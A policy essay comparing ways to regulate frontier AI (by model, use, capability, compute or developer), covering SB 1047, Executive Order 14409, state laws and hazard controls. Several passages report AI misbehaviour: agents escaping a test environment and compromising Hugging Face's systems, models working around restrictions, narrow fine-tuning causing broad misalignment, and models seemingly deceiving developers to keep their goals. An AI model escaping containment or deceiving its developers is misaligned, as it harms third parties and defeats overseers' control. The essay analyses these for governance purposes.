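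The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe answered the original essay within two months. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe (2024) agrees with many of the essay's points but objects to the blanket claim in its title. Some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or the setting where people use it, and choosing between them takes skill and care.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is useful, and O'Keefe says that some measures belong outside the model. But Narayanan and Kapoor would have regulators start outside the model and make exceptions, while O'Keefe would have them start with the particular danger and see which measure works.

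Later research has strengthened O'Keefe's case for open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed material related to biological threats from a model's training data. According to the website of Christ Church, Oxford, the model resisted retraining on as many as 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology and bioweapons, and the method was over ten times more effective than the best earlier ones. A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users or block accounts, so changing the model is nearly the only precaution left.

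The method has the drawback Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since a model that never learned the dangerous biology cannot help a vaccine researcher with it either. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work by AE Studio and Anthropic that aims to limit such knowledge while keeping it available to trusted users. Someone would again have to decide which users to trust.

### When the model carries out the attack

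In the phishing example, the criminal gives the model the harmless part of the job and does the rest alone. An AI agent can do much more of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a model that could gather information from social media, write the phishing email, take over an account, copy the data and hide the traces, and they wanted testers to give early warning of it. An agent that does all this has the information about what is behind the link because it put it there. Mythos Preview carried out the whole attack itself in its successful runs of the UK AISI's simulation.

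The context available to such an agent often shows that it is carrying out an attack, so a developer has a better chance of training it to refuse. But the context may not show whether the attack is legitimate. Companies pay security firms to break into their networks, and a hired tester takes many of the same steps as a criminal. The tester has the owner's permission, but a criminal can forge that. A criminal can also divide the attack among several agents so that each part looks harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker for agents, but it still applies to them.

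The incidents of summer 2026 are a bigger problem for a law that regulates only uses. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in July and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had bought the agents or asked them to attack the company. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that such incidents happened during research and testing, before any outsider had access to the models. A law that applies only once a customer uses a product would have applied too late. Legislators could count a company's own tests as a use, but they would then be supervising how the developer works.

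Narayanan and Kapoor limited their essay to misuse and said the argument was weaker for accidents, so these incidents do not refute it. The incidents do support O'Keefe, because a tendency to work around restrictions is part of the trained model and is present in every product that uses the model. However, a properly sealed test environment would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tended to do. MacCarthy and Beier blame both the unsolved problem of making models follow instructions and the companies' inadequate test procedures.

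A company can also make a model dangerous while adapting it for an ordinary use. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that retraining a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in other areas. The researchers caution that their tests may not predict practical harm. But if a regulator checks only the intended use, a model could pass and still misbehave when a customer asks about something else.

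### Regulating the blender instead of the motor

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument most directly supports regulating what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?* traces the comparison to Narayanan and Kapoor and agrees that it is better to regulate the blenders and bombs than the motors. If motor makers were liable for everything other companies built with their motors, they would have good reason to sell fewer.

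Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a similar case in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. The developer of a web browser or word processor cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. Howard thinks that if the makers of such general tools were held liable, only big businesses with large legal teams could make them. He would regulate AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage.

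A major practical advantage of regulating uses is that the regulator knows what to test. For software that summarises doctors' notes, a health regulator can compare the summaries with the originals, count how often the software leaves out an allergy, and check whether a doctor reads the summary before prescribing. The same model would need none of these checks in a restaurant's booking system. Jones's crash test would need a model with a known purpose, and regulating by use gives a general-purpose model one.

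Much of the necessary law already exists. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, note that regulators had applied sector-specific rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. Some people want to adapt these rules to newer models, while others want new laws or even a new agency. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills cover subjects ranging from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI. Rules about how AI is used would suit the first two much better than the third.

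The motor comparison fails for the most capable models. Someone who puts a motor in a bomb still has to build the rest of the bomb, but Mythos Preview, with a coding tool and a target, could plan and carry out most of an attack. Criminals will also ignore rules on how they may use a model, just as they ignore existing laws against hacking and fraud. Use-based rules are most convincing for hospitals, banks and employers, which have licences or reputations to lose. For malicious use, they add little to the criminal law, and most of the protection has to come from defences such as email scanners and patches. Partly for such reasons, a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate large developers rather than models or uses.

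### Who has to do the work

Regulating uses instead of models shifts the burden of regulation from a handful of developers to everyone who builds on their models, and possibly to everyone who uses them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines "downstream" developers, the companies and individuals who modify models trained by other, "upstream" developers. There are many of them around the world, from hobbyists to large corporations, and regulation tends to burden the small ones more. Downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to find or fix its problems.

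If 5,000 companies have built products on a model with a flaw that leaks customers' data, and each spends $10,000 looking for the flaw, they spend $50 million in total, and some will still miss it. The original developer could look for it once, with full access to the model, and fix it for everybody. Howard's worry about burdening developers therefore also applies to use-based laws, which can spare a small model developer while imposing the same costs on thousands of even smaller firms. In an early version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) similarly warned that rules for application companies alone could burden the "little guy" and fail to reach the firms with the most influence over the technology.

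A well-designed law can avoid much of this by covering only dangerous uses, as Howard suggests. The restaurant with the booking system would have no new duties, and the hospital already has staff who handle safety rules. But someone still has to find the flaws that a dangerous use inherits from the model. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for upstream developers will be needed to address the risks from later modifications, perhaps with limited duties for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also recognise the danger that upstream developers will forbid useful modifications to protect themselves.

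### How a safety rule can make a product less safe

Rules for application companies can also change how the original developer behaves. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *PNAS*, July 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do, to work out how two companies would respond to a minimum safety standard.

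The developer of a general-purpose model first decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular market and can improve its performance or safety but cannot reduce either. Customers pay more for a better or safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise faster and faster as it invests more. Both want to maximize profit, and the developer correctly predicts what the specialist will do. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product or both, and a specialist that cannot make a profit can leave the market.

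In the paper's basic example, the companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the units of safety it contributes. If the developer contributes *d* units and the finished product has *s* units, the developer's profit from safety is 0.5*s* − *d*², and the specialist's is 0.5*s* − (*s* − *d*)². Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 units, because any more would add more to its costs than to its revenue. The finished product therefore has 0.5 units of safety.

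Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing. By contributing nothing, the developer earns 0.20 from safety instead of about 0.19, so it stops investing. The specialist does more work than before, but only enough to comply, and the product ends up less safe. The equations give the following results for this rule and three alternatives.

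| Minimum safety level | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the product only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the product only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the model and 1.0 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

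Each company also earns about 0.19 from performance, so the specialist stays in business even when it loses money on safety. A safety minimum of 0.6 makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for the whole improvement. When both companies have to meet minimums, safety doubles and both make more money, because neither can leave the safety work to the other.

In this example, the rule backfires only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some backfiring rule exists whenever costs take this general form and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The effect persisted in simulations that let the companies negotiate how to share the revenue, but only in a narrow range, and it reduced safety modestly. Backfiring requires a minimum no higher than the level companies would reach anyway. That range is mathematically narrow,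 but a cautious regulator could easily set a minimum within it by writing the industry's current practice into law.

The paper contains no data on real companies, and Laufer and colleagues do not offer it as a prediction about any existing law. Their analysis includes only one developer. They suggest that competition could reduce the effect, because specialists would prefer to buy a safer model. This is a serious limitation, since several large companies compete to sell models.

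Other assumptions may make the problem look smaller than it is. The paper assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer leaves out. In an article for a general audience, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that a company making software for clinical notes cannot easily identify vulnerabilities inherited from the original model. The company might then formally meet the legal minimum and still sell a product with the developer's flaw. Williams and colleagues point out that real specialists can also make a model less safe by removing safeguards when they retrain it.

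The result concerns companies that build products, and is not evidence against email scanners, faster patching or laws against fraud. It weakens the case for regulating only uses, at least where the developer could have fixed the problem more cheaply. The EU's AI Act already places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models and on companies that build applications with them. Laufer and colleagues' work supports this division, but does not show how demanding either set of duties should be.

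## The case for regulating capabilities and hazards

O'Keefe advises starting with the particular danger, which suggests a narrower kind of law. Legislators can name the ability they fear, such as taking over a company's network without human help, and regulate only models that have it. Or they can leave models alone and control the hazards a capable model could make use of, for example by making it harder to buy the DNA of a dangerous virus. Neither law would impose special rules on a model that can draft contracts well but is poor at writing software exploits, however large it is.

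Many existing laws are instead triggered by a model's size, which they measure by training compute (the number of calculations a developer uses to train the model). Supporters of the narrower approach want to replace this trigger.

### Counting calculations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold was 10^26 in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, and in SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. Engineers estimate a model's training FLOP by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by about six. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold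 but below the American one.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts and know which laws will apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists this among the main advantages of a compute threshold, along with regulators' ability to verify the figure. The rationale for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was that the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or fewer, so a model above the threshold would be more powerful than anything regulators had seen.

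Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability weakens whenever engineers find a more efficient way to train. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small, cheap "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. It solved 70% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, while the larger o1-preview solved about 45%. OpenAI did not publish o1-mini's training compute, but a model that small is very unlikely to have used close to 10^26 FLOP. Reasoning models also get some of their ability from calculations they do while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A customer who pays for longer reasoning can therefore get a more capable system without any change in the model's legal status.

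The amount of computing power used to train a model can be ambiguous. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Now suppose a larger model, with a trillion weights, generated all of that training text. Generating text takes about two calculations per weight per token, which adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25. The new model is over the threshold only if generating its training text counts as part of training it. SB 1047's definition covered models "trained using" a certain quantity of computing power, which did not settle this question.

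Regulators can update a threshold, but they have often been slow to do so. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete too, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Today, a US agency usually has to publish a proposal and answer comments before it can change such a rule, a process that takes several months to several years.

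Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency with explicit authority to raise or lower a compute threshold might therefore be unable to switch to a better measure. The EU is more flexible. The European Commission can amend the threshold, and it can designate a model that falls below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

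### Naming the ability instead

Biden's order contained a second definition, based on dangerous capabilities. It covered broad models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws "against a wide range of potential targets". This describes Mythos Preview rather well, though the order came two and a half years before Anthropic announced the model. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards. But companies could not easily tell whether their models met it, so the reporting duties depended on the compute threshold until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria.

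A capability definition does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper, because it applies however the model got the ability. *Legal Considerations* identifies two drawbacks. Capabilities are much harder to measure than compute, and nobody can measure them until after training. A law triggered only by capabilities can therefore govern a model's release, but it comes too late to govern its training.

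The same paper discusses a definition based on ignorance, which would cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand. American chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from an official list as new. Models would leave the category as regulators came to understand them. That would suit a law meant to guard against surprises, but the definition would no longer cover a well-understood model, which can still be good at hacking.

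### SB 1047 from draft to veto

The March 2024 draft of SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, used compute to decide which models to examine and capability to decide what their developers had to do. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any others likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Developers had to consider whether a covered model had a "hazardous capability", which the draft defined by the harm that could result. The harms that counted were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage by the model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for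 a human, and other threats of comparable severity. Each harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, such a capability. It had to allow a margin for safety and for later changes, including retraining by outside experts, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not exclude the capability could still train the model, but it needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down, a written safety protocol and tests after training. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not train or release the model.

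The draft asked developers to show, before training a model, that it would lack dangerous abilities. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had little basis for ruling out a dangerous hacking ability, even though Opus 4.6 was poor at writing exploits. The word "reasonably" meant that developers did not need certainty, but tests are better at finding abilities than at ruling them out, so it was unclear how many failed attempts to elicit an ability would be enough. A cautious developer would probably have accepted the extra duties instead of seeking the exclusion.

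The state's task was comparatively simple because one convincing demonstration that the model could carry out such an attack would contradict the developer's certificate, even if no attack had occurred. However, a developer that had made an honest mistake remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The attorney general could obtain remedies only after harm or when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

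By August, legislators had removed the term "hazardous capability" from the bill, along with the duty to rule out such a capability. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), instead defined "critical harm" and required developers to take reasonable care.

| | Draft of March 2024 | Bill passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs, plus some expensive retrained versions |
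| Central question | Does the model have a hazardous capability? | Does it pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm? |
| Developer's task | Reasonably exclude the capability, or accept extra duties | Take reasonable care to avoid the risk |
| Public information | Harm must be significantly harder without a covered model | No liability for harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere |

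The August bill would have been much easier for a careful developer to satisfy. The developer could have pointed to its tests, security and safety protocol without having to show that its model lacked a particular ability. The tests could also have taken safeguards into account, so a model that was good at hacking might have passed if it had strong filters. In exchange, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

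The new wording made it harder for the state to stop a release, because it would have to prove that the risk was unreasonable. That requires evidence about probabilities and about what other careful companies do, so a successful hacking demonstration would not be enough by itself. But the state could now criticise a developer for poor testing or a weak protocol without first proving that the model had any particular ability.

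The exclusion for public information would also have caused disputes. It would clearly have covered a textbook fact about a pathogen, but not a new exploit for a previously unknown flaw. A model that combined details from a hundred published papers into one working protocol would have been a harder case. An ordinary person could find every detail but could not put them together, and the bill did not specify whether the exclusion depended on finding the details or on being able to combine them.

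The change to the trigger received less attention but might have mattered more in the long run. The earlier version could cover an efficient model based on its performance. The August version removed that criterion and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Legal Considerations* explains that the cost floor changed nothing at first, because training with more than 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million. But computing gets cheaper. If a training run that cost $150 million in 2024 later cost $75 million, the law would no longer cover the resulting model, even though it would be just as capable. A state agency could have updated the compute threshold, but apart from inflation adjustments, only new legislation could have changed the cost floor.

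Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting. The second objection is the case for regulating uses. The first is a good criticism of a compute trigger with a cost floor, but the March draft would not have answered it either, because its test was similar general performance, which a small model built only for biology might lack. Biden's order had addressed such models with a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which put duties on large developers.

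### A secret test for hacking

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, names one feared capability, skill at cyberattacks, and sets no compute threshold. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has the leading role, and its director makes the determination after consulting other officials.

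The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026).

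This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new law from Congress or an existing statutory power, and the order does not invoke one.

Although access is voluntary, Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a company cannot opt out of having the NSA assess its model, and the agency decides whether to share the result. Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label has no direct legal consequence under the order, but investors, customers and other governments might still pay attention to it.

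There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. Published tasks could end up in training data and spoil the results, and they may reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. Using them would take time, but it would let somebody check the test without publishing it.

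The order is also narrow. A model that gave excellent help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order could also leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

### After the August deadline

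A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, but the government would not release it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three days later, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still not public by 13 October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models it covered.

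Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources briefed on the White House meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, which involves officials from several agencies, the company has to limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes sense because an early version may lack both the abilities and the safeguards of the finished product.

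If this account is right, the framework has moved some way from the order's original idea. A model's score on a hacking benchmark doesn't depend on whether another model is better. "State-of-the-art" is relative, so a model could leave the category when a rival overtakes it, even though it can still break into the same networks.

The framework also excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on the day the White House told developers this, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open-source AI for worldwide use at a security conference. The administration has an economic reason for the exemption, but the case for testing before release is strongest for models that nobody can recall. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, later said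 "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA can download an open-weight model once it is released, but attackers can too.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of President Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It points to the order of events. On 12 June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and wrote that it did so at the government's request. It released the model widely on 9 July, after the administration had approved. This is good evidence that OpenAI treated the request almost as an instruction, but weaker evidence about the framework, which did not yet exist. Nobody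 has seen what happens to a company that refuses.

The public may also learn less about the results than it used to. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd asked about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are true, fewer people can check the answer to the legal question in the United States, even though that question is more precise than it was under the compute threshold.

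### Banning the signs of superintelligence

Executive Order 14409 can use a rough definition because the definition has few consequences. Much more would depend on the definitions in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

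If a superintelligent system could escape human control, a law that applied only once the system existed would be useless, so legislators have to list precursors, traits that appear earlier. But the earlier a trait appears, the more likely it is that harmless systems have it too. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the list already covers existing AI.

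Supporters could reply that a pause is supposed to affect existing AI. That is consistent, but it makes the bill a ban on a large part of the current industry, and supporters would have to defend it as one. The objection would matter much less if the same traits led only to a duty to report and to let inspectors in, because wrongly flagging a harmless system would then cause only inconvenience.

In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The ban targets an activity, so inspectors could look for it in a company's records instead of inferring it from test scores. The line would still be hard to draw, because programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, and some of that code helps train the next model. A workable ban would have to specify how much of the work humans must do or approve, and there is no agreed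 way to measure that.

### Controls on the hazard itself

A bioterrorist with perfect instructions from an AI model still needs a pathogen. One way to get a dangerous virus is to order pieces of its DNA from a company that makes DNA to order. These companies can compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse to ship. This control works regardless of where the attacker got help.

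In the United States, the main rules on screening have worked through research grants. A 2024 federal framework told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Neither measure legally required every supplier to screen, so a terrorist with private money would look for one that did not.

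Screening also depends on knowing what to look for. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers worked with suppliers on an update that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This fix was possible only because people trying to improve screening found the gap before someone who wanted to exploit it.

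For cyberattacks, the corresponding control is to patch software flaws before attackers find them. Suppose attackers take 100 days on average to find a particular flaw, with the same chance of success each day, and the owner takes 30 days to patch it. The chance that attackers find it first is 1 − e^(−30/100), or about 26%. If a new model cuts the attackers' average to 20 days, the chance rises to 78%. If the owner then patches within 5 days, it falls to 22%, slightly lower than before the model existed. Real attackers don't search at a constant rate, and the calculation leaves out flaws that they found before the owner knew of them. Still, faster patching can offset a large increase in capability without anyone having to decide which model is dangerous.

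Executive Order 14409 has a section on such defences, and most of its deadlines came before those for testing models. The order directed CISA to issue binding directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal networks, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also set up a clearinghouse in which the government and companies would coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and decide which patches are most urgent.

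These measures have limited legal force. CISA's directives bind federal agencies, but the clearinghouse is voluntary, and the order creates no new duty for a hospital to act on a warning it receives. Funding is also uncertain, because the order relies on existing funds and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of software and connected devices, from September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and, from December 2027, to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period.

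### What each approach has to get right

A capability trigger depends on an accurate test. If the NSA's benchmark misses a model's hacking ability, the model is not a covered frontier model, and the rest of the voluntary scheme doesn't apply to it. The benchmark also needs constant revision, since a task that only the best model could do in June may be routine by December. A compute threshold is easier to check, because a developer can calculate the compute used and an auditor can repeat the calculation.

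Hazard controls don't require testing the model. They also protect against models that the August framework leaves out, because a patched server resists attack whether the attacker uses an open-weight model from China or a closed model from California. They are therefore probably the safest investment a government can make while it is unsure how to test models. They help even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated, because criminals also exploit unpatched flaws without AI.

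They work only if somebody foresees the hazard and there is a point where people can control it. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and software makers can issue patches. Harmful manipulation, one of the four risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice, has no obvious equivalent. Banks can delay suspicious payments, but that protects only against manipulation for money. A model that worked around its restrictions in a new way might also do damage that no one had thought to defend against.

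A capability trigger has the same weakness, because testers look for the abilities that worry them. A compute threshold is crude, but it can bring a model to a regulator's attention before anybody knows what the model can do, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. The March draft of SB 1047 sensibly combined the two triggers. It used compute to determine who had to look for dangerous abilities, and capability to determine who had to take precautions. Its mistake was to require developers to establish before training whether a model would have those abilities. A law could keep the combination but require only a forecast before training and tests before release, with stronger safeguards if the tests find a dangerous ability. It would still miss small, specialised models unless it set a lower threshold for them, as Biden's order did for biology.

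## The case for regulating the developer

A capability test cannot bring a model under a law until the model exists, and a compute threshold misses models that become capable with little compute. To avoid both problems, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law regulate companies rather than individual models. If a company spends enough on advanced AI, the law would apply to its development work as a whole, whichever models it trains. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later worked in the White House and is now at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

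### A trigger that an accountant can check

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, the law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so a bank that spent heavily on fraud-detection software would be exempt. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and they want a threshold high enough to exclude startups.

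Spending, like training compute, is a proxy for danger. But the list of big spenders changes more slowly than training methods do, and legislators with no technical background can understand it. A law that regulates developers also doesn't have to define where one model ends and the next begins, which is difficult when companies update their models almost weekly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan considered having the law name the dangerous properties directly, but decided that these are still too "murky and contested" to trigger a law. In some experiments, for example, models seemed to deceive their developers to keep their original goals, but researchers disagree about whether this predicts behaviour in real use. A legislature that wanted to cover deceptive models would have to pick a measure and a passing score before researchers had agreed on either. Such properties are also likely to emerge during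 training, when they are hardest to measure.

A trigger based on dangerous properties would also give companies a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the company under the law. The public depends on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks. With a spending trigger, the law covers the company whatever its tests find. A bad result could still lead to heavier duties, so some of the incentive not to look would remain.

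This is a good argument about what should trigger regulation, but it settles less about what duties regulation should impose. A regulator who supervises a company will eventually have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach faces many of the same questions as a law about models. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, and mention options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections of a nuclear power plant. Their proposal mostly gives the regulator time to learn what it needs to know.

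### Banks and drugs

American law regulates drugs one product at a time, but regulates banks and insurers largely as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to what can go wrong after a sale. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions do not normally make it riskier, but a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight if its internal processes fail. A model that runs on its developer's computers is more like the bank's product, because the developer can retrain it, loosen a filter or fail to notice a new jailbreak. A test result may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's risk a few months later.

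Some risks have nothing to do with a model's properties. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Each might pass its own test, but using them together would be dangerous.

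The comparison with banks has limits. Bank supervisors have many past failures to learn from and can measure a bank's capital against its loans, but no similar ratio exists for an AI company. The comparison also fits only models that stay under the developer's control. An open-weight model, like a drug, leaves that control once it is released.

### Three state laws

In September 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the first American law aimed specifically at frontier AI. It was a much lighter successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with SB 315. The table draws on comparisons in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and by the law firm Cooley.

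| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
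| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who checks | State officials | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State officials and, from 2028, an independent auditor every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The safety framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, as defined by the laws, protects its unreleased weights and responds to incidents. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. This summer's escapes from test environments happened during such internal use.

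These laws place duties on the company, but only if one of its models passes a compute threshold. A firm with billions in revenue has no duties if all its models stay below 10^26 operations, however capable they are. A firm that spends $2 billion a year on training but sells nothing would have only the lighter duties, because it has no revenue. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) calls the same gap in an earlier federal draft the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover such a company in full. They also thought that combining a compute trigger with duties on the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step.

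The state laws also require a report before the release of a new or "substantially modified" model, so somebody has to decide whether an update changes a model enough to require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company disclose at regular intervals whether any of its models had gained a major new capability or a dangerous propensity, and report big decisions between those disclosures.

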